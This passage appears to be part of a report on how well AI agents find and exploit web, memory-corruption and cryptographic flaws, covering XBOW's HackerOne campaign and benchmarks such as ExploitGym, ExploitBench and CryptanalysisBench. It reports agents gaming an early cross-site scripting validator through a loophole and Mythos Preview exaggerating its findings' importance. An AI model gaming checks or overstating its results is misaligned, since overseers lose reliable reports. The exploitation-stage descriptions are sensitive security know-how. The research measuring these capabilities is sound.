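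The agents also cheated. An early version of the cross-site scripting validator didn't check what type of address it had received, so an agent found a type that would run a script even if the site had no flaw. Dolan-Gavitt's team had to fix several loopholes like this.

IDOR and business-logic errors are hard to validate automatically. An automated check can confirm that an agent opened a record, but not whether the owner meant the record to be private. Some home storage devices, for example, deliberately let their users read every file. XBOW could test for such flaws only after a person had decided what should be secret and planted a string there. With this setup, its agent found a flaw that let it bypass the access rules in Redmine, a project management program.

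### XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* is the company's own account of the campaign. XBOW had already tested its system on CTF challenges and on open-source programs whose code the system could read. On HackerOne, the system worked on live sites without access to their source code, and the sites' owners judged its reports.

It also offered far too many targets, in the hundreds of thousands. XBOW used language models and some manual work to read each programme's rules, though one programme that banned automatic scanners still had to remove XBOW. It then scored the sites on signals such as their underlying technology, login forms, protective filters and number of reachable pages. To avoid testing copies, it grouped near-identical sites by comparing their content and screenshots. XBOW also concentrated on particular classes of flaw.

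The system submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW calls the findings fully automated, but its security team reviewed each one before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. At the time of the announcement, the reports had the following statuses.

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it |
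| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported it |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw no need to act |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report fell outside the programme or was wrong |
| New or pending | 158 | The owner had not yet decided |

Owners had therefore accepted 433 reports, about 41% of the total. The share was 49% among the 886 reports with a decision, or 72% if duplicates count as real flaws. XBOW says many of the reports marked "informative" concerned flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as those in another company's software. XBOW also claims in its post that owners confirmed every submission, which these figures contradict.

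XBOW gives severity ratings only for the 90 days before the announcement. Owners rated 885 reports in that period: 54 critical (6%), 242 high, 524 medium (59%) and 65 low. That is more than twice as many reports as owners had accepted during the whole campaign. At least 452 of the rated reports must therefore have been duplicates, rejected or undecided, so the 54 critical ratings don't amount to 54 confirmed critical flaws.

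Some of the discoveries were serious. One was a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' remote-access product for companies. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the country rankings compare how much reputation each participant gained and include only people who chose to list their country. HackerOne awards 7 reputation points for a triaged or resolved report and 2 for some duplicates, so a participant can rise by sending many acceptable reports. This suits a system that can test thousands of sites at once. A separate board counts only high and critical findings.

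Waisman (2025) later announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also come first in the global ranking for the second quarter, and that XBOW would stop pursuing the leaderboard. He added that automation would free human testers to look for "application-specific bugs". Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the result showed AI could find "certain types of vulnerabilities". He announced plans to rank companies separately from individuals.

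### Skill or selection?

The ranking can't show that AI is better at web attacks than at other kinds, because bounty programmes mostly list websites and online services, and XBOW built its system to test these. A new attack on a cipher or a smart lock's chip would do little to raise a system's rank, however good AI might be at finding one.

The ranking also hides large differences between classes of web flaw. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that autonomous agents sent HackerOne more than 1,100 submissions during the period covered by HackerOne's 2025 report. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of those were cross-site scripting. HackerOne (2025) counts over 560 valid reports. XBOW alone had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by June 2025, so if the periods largely overlap, HackerOne's figures mostly describe XBOW.

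*be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026) repeats a colleague's estimate that cross-site scripting earned about 90% of XBOW's score. The estimate is second-hand, and the essay's writer founded another company in the field, but HackerOne's 78% makes it plausible. The essay also puts XBOW's total bounties since February 2024 at less than $40,000, far below what full-time professionals earn. According to the essay, most of the programmes XBOW reported to paid nothing. XBOW's own account partly supports this, because it attributes most of the 303 triaged reports to disclosure programmes, which usually don't pay. They probably also attract fewer skilled hunters, which leaves more easy flaws to find.

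Cross-site scripting could dominate XBOW's submissions because AI is good at finding it, because it is common, or because XBOW could prove it. XBOW could confirm cross-site scripting with a browser check on any public site, whereas proving a business-logic error required a person to plant a secret in advance. A company that wants to avoid false reports will submit more of the flaws it can verify.

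XBOW's earlier tests on open-source web applications help a little to distinguish these explanations. XBOW controlled the targets, so it could plant strings to check for several classes of flaw. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the system attacked each application 100 times for each of four goals: reading files or running commands, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and, where there was a database, SQL injection. Cross-site scripting still made up just over half of the 174 flaws that XBOW reported, compared with 8% for server-side request forgery and less than 1% for SQL injection. Neither a shortage of attempts nor the lack of a reliable check explains that gap. The applications may have contained more cross-site scripting flaws.

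Across HackerOne as a whole, valid IDOR reports rose 29% in 2025 and other reports of improper access control rose 18%, while cross-site scripting reports declined, according to *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*. The autonomous agents were therefore concentrated in cross-site scripting as reports of it were falling. Even so, site owners accepted 433 of XBOW's reports on live systems, which is good evidence that AI could find many real web flaws by mid-2025.

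### Flaws that defeated the agents

A test with a fixed set of challenges avoids some of these selection effects, since the agents can't choose easy targets. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 challenges from XBOW's public benchmark, chosen to cover 14 classes of flaw. XBOW had not published solutions to them. The researchers first solved all 30 by hand so they could see exactly where each agent went wrong.

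The researchers built three harnesses. In the simplest, one agent did everything. The second added an evaluator that could reject proposed actions, and the third also had a planner that explored the site and wrote a plan of attack. Each harness ran three times per challenge with a limit of 50 steps. The researchers also ran Claude Code with the Opus 4.5 model once per challenge.

GPT-4.1 solved 9 challenges in the simplest harness. GPT-5 solved 19 at least once in each of the three harnesses, and Claude Code also solved 19. The more elaborate harnesses made success more consistent. With GPT-5, the lone agent solved 12 challenges on all three attempts, and the full team solved 16.

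The stronger agents also failed on the same kinds of challenge, including business logic, race conditions, blind SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The planner recognised the flaw in all three cross-site scripting challenges, but none was solved because the harnesses for the researchers' agents and Claude Code had no browser in which to run a script. XBOW, which did better on this kind of flaw, had a browser.

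The race-condition failure was also partly technical, because the researchers' agents could send only one request at a time. Claude Code could in principle have worked in parallel, but it failed to identify that the challenge required this.

In blind SQL injection, the site never displays the database's answer, so the agent has to infer it slowly, piece by piece, from how the site behaves. Bouchari and colleagues found that this long exchange filled the model's context and that the model's reasoning became less consistent.

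In the business-logic challenges, the agents looked for familiar technical faults such as injection and didn't work out what the application was supposed to do. A browser or parallel requests wouldn't fix that. The planner identified the flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agents solved 19 of those. Three of the four they didn't solve were the cross-site scripting challenges, where they lacked a browser. Most of their other failures came from not recognising the flaw rather than being unable to exploit it.

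The agents also got sidetracked after making progress. In one run, an agent confirmed an IDOR flaw at its ninth step, then tried half a dozen unrelated ideas before exploiting it. In another, an agent found a way around the site's filter by step 31, then spent many of its remaining steps searching image files for the flag.

Bouchari and colleagues take the shared ceiling of 19 as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but the evidence for such a broad claim is thin. The set contains only three business-logic challenges, one race condition and one blind SQL injection, and both of the stronger models date from 2025. Claude Code had only one attempt at each challenge. The step limit may also have mattered, since the lone agent's failed runs often reached it.

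The contests that Macaulay and colleagues followed in 2025–26 suggest a similar division. Leading models could handle classic SQL injection, predictable IDOR flaws and common forms of server-side request forgery. They could also connect several weak clues into a working attack, which used to distinguish good human players. They still had trouble with business-logic errors specific to one application, race conditions, deliberately scrambled code that runs in the visitor's browser, and request smuggling, in which two servers differ on where one visitor's request ends and the next begins.

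The Warwick researchers attribute this resistance to a lack of published examples. A model can recognise a type of flaw that people have written about many times, but an unusual sequence of events in one application has no precedent. They expect the protection to weaken once someone publishes a write-up. Bouchari and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their agents solved 19 challenges that had no official solutions to copy, presumably because the types of flaw were familiar. But the agents missed business-logic errors, which are also well documented. Finding such an error requires understanding what the particular service is for, so more write-ups may help less with these errors than with injection.

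The Warwick researchers describe a contest, Insomni'hack, in which the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The remaining three involved a file of about eight gigabytes, a game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person. These show that physical and social obstacles can hinder AI, but they give little evidence about which website flaws are difficult.

### Live sites and newer models in 2026

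XBOW has continued to test new models on a benchmark of known flaws in open-source applications. The system has to find and exploit each flaw on a running site. GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10% (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. If Opus 4.6's 18% miss rate applies to both comparisons, Mythos missed about 10% without the code, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. A finding counted only if the system validated it within 80 actions.

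These figures show rapid progress on the flaws in the benchmark, but they come from a company that sells such tests. The benchmark includes only flaws that an automatic check can confirm, which probably leaves out many business-logic errors. The models may also have seen benchmark material during training.

XBOW also tested how much access to the live site matters. Every flaw in this part of the benchmark could be found by reading the source code carefully enough, yet Mythos Preview's performance fell more without the live site than without the code. Other models lost even more. XBOW has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the software that connects models to live sites, but the result makes technical sense. Many web flaws come from settings or from the way separate programs fit together, and an agent can confirm these only by testing them on a running site.

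Mythos Preview was less impressive at judging its own findings. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but sometimes rejected real flaws too because the evidence didn't match the exact wording of its instructions. It also exaggerated the practical importance of its findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that other security companies had similar experiences and got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

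Independent bounty hunters have built their own systems. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes a Claude-based system that he and a colleague ran on live targets in the first half of 2026. It produced 126 reports for HackerOne programmes, Google's own programme and other organisations. Of these, 77 were accepted or still under review, 35 were duplicates and 14 were informative or not applicable. The two men describe 89% of the reports as confirmed real, but that figure includes those still under review.

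Those 126 reports remained after extensive sorting of the system's raw findings, about 80% of which were false. Adding a second agent whose only job was to disprove each finding reduced the false share to about 60%. An AI reviewer therefore helped much less than XBOW's browser check, which can rule out a false claim of cross-site scripting by running the script.

At first the system mostly found duplicates and trivial problems because it wasn't logged in. Websites try to block automated logins, and at one point the system used 80% of its tokens trying to get past the login page. Once it could stay logged in, it began to find IDOR and other access-control flaws, many of them serious. Thacker and his colleague say this change improved quality more than anything else, including new models. About 70% of their reports were high or critical severity, compared with a third of the XBOW reports that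 owners rated in 2025.

This suggests that AI earlier found few access-control flaws partly because agents lacked accounts, without which they can't compare what different customers are allowed to see. Newer models may also log in more easily. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 logged in with roughly half as many steps as the next best model. IDOR flaws also have a simple pattern that an agent can test on any site, whereas a business-logic error may look like normal use even to a logged-in agent.

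The platforms have published less about which flaws AI finds in 2026. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers a bounty programme for WordPress, software that runs many websites. The share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the spring. This share includes any use of AI, even asking a chatbot for advice. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and blames the increase on language models making reports so easy to produce.

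HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports across its whole platform between July 2025 and June 2026. The backlog of valid reports awaiting a fix had grown by 131% since 2024, even though owners were fixing flaws faster. HackerOne's public summary doesn't break down the AI agents' reports by type of flaw, so it doesn't show whether cross-site scripting still dominates them.

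## Memory corruption

Exploiting a memory corruption flaw usually takes several more steps than exploiting a website flaw. At the start of 2026, AI models could find many memory corruption flaws and crash the programs that contained them, but they rarely got further. Within months, the strongest models could complete the later steps too, sometimes against well-protected software.

### From a flaw to control

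To attack the photo viewer that copies an oversized picture over neighbouring memory, an attacker first has to find the missing length check. They can read the code or use fuzzing, which means feeding the program millions of random files to find one that crashes it.

The attacker then has to make the viewer run the faulty code. The viewer may run it only for one rare picture format, and only after checking the rest of the file. The doctored file has to pass those checks and still contain too much data.

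Reaching the flaw may have no visible effect, because the surplus data can land in memory the viewer isn't using. To crash the viewer, the attacker has to corrupt a value it needs, but almost any wrong value will do.

The next stage requires a particular value to be right, because the attacker wants to choose what the program writes and where, or to read a chosen part of its memory. Security researchers call this ability a primitive. To get one, the attacker has to work out what lies beside the overflowing block, and often has to influence how the viewer arranges its memory so that something useful sits there.

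Modern systems add protections that make even a good primitive hard to use. Address randomisation loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as code, so the attacker can't hide instructions in the picture and has to reuse pieces of the viewer's own code. A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, so an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the machine.

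An attacker may need one flaw to reveal a memory address, another to write to that address and a third to escape the sandbox. The attack fails if any of these steps fails.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) turns these stages into a scale for testing AI, using 41 repaired flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The scale has 16 abilities in five tiers: running the faulty code, triggering the flaw, reading and writing inside V8's sandbox, doing the same outside it, and taking control. Agents score only for abilities they demonstrate. To check that an agent can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the grading software puts a random number there, and the agent's exploit has to return it.

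### Why it looked safe from language models

Until early 2026, many CTF players thought binary exploitation was safe from AI. Macaulay and colleagues give two main reasons. A compiled program consists of machine instructions, usually without the names and comments that make source code readable, so a language model had little information to use. Exploitation also depends on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as what is next to a given block of memory. People learn these facts by trial and error in a debugger, which early models couldn't operate.

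Agents can use a decompiler to read the program and a debugger to test their ideas. Longer context windows have also helped. The first widely used models could take in about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, often too few to fit a whole challenge. By early 2026 some could take in nearly a million, enough for a challenge, its source code and a long record of debugging.

The Warwick researchers say players lost their confidence at the 2026 qualifiers of DiceCTF, a contest known for its hard binary exploitation challenges. AI models solved all but one of the challenges. The exception, which was the hardest in the category, required exploiting the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers also say models were unexpectedly good at browser exploitation, which they attribute partly to the large amount of published research on browsers.

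One of the researchers, a specialist in the field, gave this account. It omits the number of challenges and how much people helped the models, so it isn't enough to calculate a success rate. But it does suggest that making a compiled program hard to read gives it little protection. According to the researchers, removing the source code, stripping out names or scrambling the program made challenges less fun for people but hardly slowed the models. Making programs large didn't slow them either, because a model reads code much faster than a person.

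### What Mythos Preview changed

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it published very different results for Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test that Anthropic regularly runs on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important software. Simpler tools had therefore already found many of the easy flaws in these projects.

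The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, where a program accepts outside input. Each model gets one run at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on five tiers. The tiers range from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

| Severity | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
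|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The ten hijacks were in ten separate, fully patched targets. Only about one in 700 runs ended in a hijack, but that isn't Mythos Preview's success rate at exploitation, because most entry points probably had no exploitable flaw left to find. The comparison with the two older models is more informative. Mythos Preview caused about twice as many minor crashes, but it was the only one of the three to take control of a target.

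A second test started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and came close 29 more times. These figures count attempts, not different flaws. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences.

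The flaws that Mythos Preview found in real software show how much the later stages still varied:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The thousand runs that produced it and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.
- In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that overwrites a few bytes of memory. Anthropic thinks this would be hard to turn into an exploit.
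- In software that separates customers' virtual machines from one another, it found a way to write outside the permitted memory but couldn't build a working exploit.
- In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gives an attacker on the internet full control of some file servers. Nobody helped after the first request.

The FreeBSD flaw was unusually easy to exploit. The compiler had left out the canary that would normally detect the overflow, and FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's location in memory. Someone who read only the faulty code might have assumed that the canary was there and dismissed the flaw.

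Mythos Preview had more trouble with the Linux kernel. It found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine and tried to gain full control. Anthropic reports nearly a dozen exploits of this type, each combining two to four flaws. In one, the model used the first flaw to find where the kernel was in memory, so it could direct the others at the right addresses.

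The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model picked the 40 that looked most exploitable and wrote a working exploit in more than half of its attempts. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases, though, the model referred to exploitation guides that other people had published.

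### Crashes are a poor guide to control

CyberGym, the best-known benchmark of real memory flaws, tests an early stage of exploitation. The agent gets a description of each of 1,507 old flaws in open-source projects and has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a limited-release model for security work), 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

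These scores probably can't rise much further. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. It also thinks that agents lose points for crashing the program through a different flaw, which the instructions don't clearly forbid. When a crash through any flaw counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time.

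*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the rest of the process, from a known flaw to a working attack. Its benchmark has 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code that the system should forbid and use it to retrieve a hidden flag. A separate AI judge checks that the agent used the intended flaw. The models ran with their makers' safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress.

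Most of the 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, so the two benchmarks allow a rough comparison between crashing a program and taking control of it. Opus 4.6 crashed about 70% of CyberGym's targets but took control in only 12 of the 520 cases (2%). Mythos Preview's CyberGym score was fairly close, at 83%, but it took control in 107 cases (21%), about nine times as many.

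Some failures were unavoidable. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can give an attacker control, even without the protections. A two-hour limit also kept Mythos Preview from solving some tasks. When given six hours, it was still solving new tasks near the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the main protections off, then repeated each model's successful tasks with protections such as address randomisation and V8's sandbox on. In the table, the first number in each pair is the number of successes without these protections, and the second is how many of those tasks still succeeded with them on.

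| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

The protections stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks. The comparison probably exaggerates the protections' effect a little, because an agent that solves a task once may fail the second time by chance, even without them.

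The researchers describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, but their figures don't clearly show this. The models solved fewer V8 tasks, but there were also far fewer to solve. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks in both groups, and GPT-5.5 solved a slightly higher share of the V8 tasks than of the ordinary ones. Kernel flaws were harder for every model, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.5.

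The agents also found flaws other than the one they were given. Mythos Preview retrieved 69 of its 226 flags through such flaws, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 of its flags that way. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided the given flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another.

### Browsers

An agent may need very little to begin with. In one ExploitGym run, GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that crashed only a version of V8 made for programmers and caused a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent worked out why the error occurred, found a related input that read memory it shouldn't, and developed this into full control. It couldn't do this again with address randomisation and the sandbox switched on.

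*ExploitBench* keeps V8's protections on. The agent receives the patch for each flaw, which shows where the mistake was, but no input that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley tested publicly available models in May 2026. These models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash V8, but nearly all failed to escape its sandbox. GPT-5.5 took full control in one case, using OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview took full control on 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard test.

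*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher figure, 21 of 41. Anthropic's researchers combined the standard test with a version in which the harness encourages the agent to continue or warns it to finish. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

Some of these exploits were also reliable, which matters when an attacker gets only one attempt. The publicly known exploits for one old flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and another expert had privately discussed the approach it used and dismissed it as too complex.

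By September 2026 the original test was too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model, Astra, scored 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on an Italian website, OpenAI also ran a new version of the test with flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0%.

Astra may have benefited from published exploits for the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, 39.0% is the better guide to how Astra would do against a newly disclosed flaw. The score is still high if the new version kept V8's protections on, as the original did.

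Full control in *ExploitBench* means control of the V8 process, which in a browser is roughly one tab. To take over the computer, an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has helped develop complete attacks of this kind. In one, a victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to gain access to the operating system's kernel. The model found and combined the initial browser flaws by itself, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend the attack.

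### Kernels

The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who takes it over can usually ignore the restrictions on individual programs. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why the kernel is harder to exploit than those programs. All programs share the kernel's memory, so unrelated activity keeps changing what lies beside a given block of memory. Many kernel flaws also depend on precise timing that the attacker can't fully control. An exploit for one version or configuration may not work on another. Debugging requires a special set-up because a crash leaves little information behind.

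*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the step between crashing a kernel and controlling it. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 25 tasks on Linux and 20 on Windows. In each task, the agent must obtain one specific primitive, such as learning where the kernel is in memory or writing a chosen number to a chosen address. Each task ran once with only a description of the flaw and its repair, and once with an example program that triggers the flaw.

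| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Without the example | 14 of 25 | 1 of 20 |
| With the example | 23 of 25 | 8 of 20 |

The example helped a great deal, so triggering the flaw was itself a serious obstacle. Even with the example, Opus 4.6 failed 12 of the 20 tasks on Windows. Jang and colleagues found that agents often managed to crash a kernel but couldn't turn the crash into the required read or write.

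The results don't show that Windows is safer than Linux. Every Windows task required an exact write, while many Linux tasks only required the agent to read something. The agents could also search the Linux source code but had to work from compiled drivers on Windows.

Opus 4.6 did much better on Linux in KEX-bench than in ExploitGym, where it exploited only one of 193 kernel flaws. KEX-bench is easier in two ways. It requires only a single primitive, whereas ExploitGym requires the agent to break out of a sandbox and take control. Each KEX-bench flaw was also checked to confirm that it could yield the requested primitive, while some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit.

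Repeated attempts let GPT-5.4 solve many more tasks. In five more runs of the Linux tasks with examples, it solved about 10 of the 25 per run on average, but it solved 21 at least once.

KEX-bench appeared in September 2026, but the strongest models it tested date from early in the year. On ExploitGym's kernel tasks, the later GPT-5.5 solved 22 with the protections off, compared with one each for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Newer models have since scored higher on ExploitGym overall. OpenAI's figures are 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Neowin reported in June, and 42.4% for Astra, as noze reported later. If Astra ran with the protections off and about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, it exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable ones. These totals don't show how many successes were in the kernel, and OpenAI may have used different time limits from the original study.

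### The case against the claims

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, and outsiders couldn't check most of its claims. It did publish digital fingerprints of some of the unreleased reports and exploits. Once Anthropic releases those files, others can use the fingerprints to confirm that it had them in April. Until then, outsiders can't verify what the files contain, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they could even be empty.

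Anthropic's main reply is that its contractors reviewed a sample of 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This suggests that most of the undisclosed flaws are real, but Anthropic paid for the review, which covered severity ratings and not whether the exploits worked.

Public records give some independent support. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models on this work, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

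Other signs suggest that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had already found 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

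The evidence on exploitation is stronger. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5, but according to Epoch AI, they were often looking at tests of an earlier version or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

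The other main objection is that the most striking results came from targets without their normal protections. This is a fair criticism of the 181 Firefox exploits and of ExploitGym's headline figure of 157. It doesn't apply to *ExploitBench*, where V8's protections were on, or to the 45 ExploitGym tasks that Mythos Preview solved with protections restored. Anthropic also says its exploits for previously unknown flaws worked on fully protected systems, though most of those exploits remain undisclosed. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Critical cyber level, which can require working exploits for many hardened systems, not just the discovery of flaws.

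Anthropic's researchers think protections that mainly make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because an agent can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They expect harder barriers, such as address randomisation and non-executable memory, to remain important. But address randomisation only works while the addresses stay secret, and in several of its Linux exploits, Mythos Preview found a second flaw that revealed them.

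## Attacks on cryptography

The thief who copied a car's key fob might have exploited a mistake in how the manufacturer used the cipher, a published weakness in the cipher, or a previously unknown one. In 2025 AI models could sometimes exploit mistakes and published weaknesses, but showed little sign of finding new weaknesses. In July 2026 researchers published several new attacks that AI had largely worked out, and one led a team of cryptographers to withdraw a proposed standard.

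### Errors in code and use

One programming mistake can undo the security of a sound algorithm. For example, a program might check that each incoming message is genuine but skip the check when the message is empty. Finding such a mistake mostly takes careful reading of the code, as with other software bugs. Correct code can also leak its key through timing or power use, but those leaks are side channels.

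Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) studied less-tested code in *CryptanalysisBench*. They gave agents the designers' own sample code for many cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in past competitions to choose a standard, and asked them to break each scheme. Five models from 2026 broke ten schemes purely because of bugs in that code, although the researchers knew of no practical attack on any of the ten.

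The sample code for two competition entries, EMBLEM and Twister, contained bugs. In EMBLEM, a routine that should have produced random numbers returned an unset value, which filled part of the public key with zeros. In Twister, a hash function (an algorithm that turns any input into a short fingerprint), the code mixed up bits with larger units and skipped parts of the message. Competition sample code gets less testing than major, widely used libraries, so these bugs were probably easier to find than bugs in those libraries.

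Models could already find the simplest of these errors in 2025. Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, broke nine of the benchmark's schemes, nearly half of them through bugs in the code.

### Known attacks on weak designs

CTF cryptography challenges usually use a construction with a known weakness. The player has to recognise the weakness and implement the textbook attack. In 2025 studies, agents' scores on such challenges ranged from about 4% in one set-up to 75% in another.

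CryptanalysisBench is a harder test because nobody planted the weaknesses, and experts had missed some of them for years. Each of its 191 tasks is based on a real scheme. Most of the schemes come from four NIST competitions, in which cryptographers from around the world propose algorithms and try to break each other's.

Each task is a "security game". A separate program, the challenger, holds the secret key and answers only certain requests, such as to encrypt a message the agent has chosen. The agent wins by doing something a secure scheme should prevent, such as recovering the key, forging a message that passes as genuine, or finding two inputs with the same hash. It has two hours to write an attack program, which the benchmark then runs against fresh keys.

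In some games, the attack has to tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted. Guessing would be right half the time, so the program plays 20 times and must win at least 17. The chance of passing by luck is

$$\sum_{i=17}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.13\%$$

Running an attack is a reliable way to check it, but only if the attack is fast enough to finish. Many advances in cryptanalysis improve attacks that would still take longer than the age of the universe, so the benchmark can't score these advances.

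Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, of which 138 have no known practical attack and four have known attacks that were too slow for Tier 1. Fluri and colleagues tested most of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength and also made up to three weakened versions of each. A separate challenge set has seven ciphers, including AES, the most widely used cipher. The researchers reduced each one to a number of rounds for which a published attack works in theory but would take too long to run.

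| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Each model had two attempts per task and needed only one success. The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the tasks.

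All five models broke the same 24 schemes in Tier 1. Several had a weak authentication tag, a short code that shows nobody has altered a message. The tag didn't depend on the message's length, so two different messages could have the same tag. About 78% of each model's Tier 1 breaks exploited the scheme's design, and the rest exploited bugs in the sample code.

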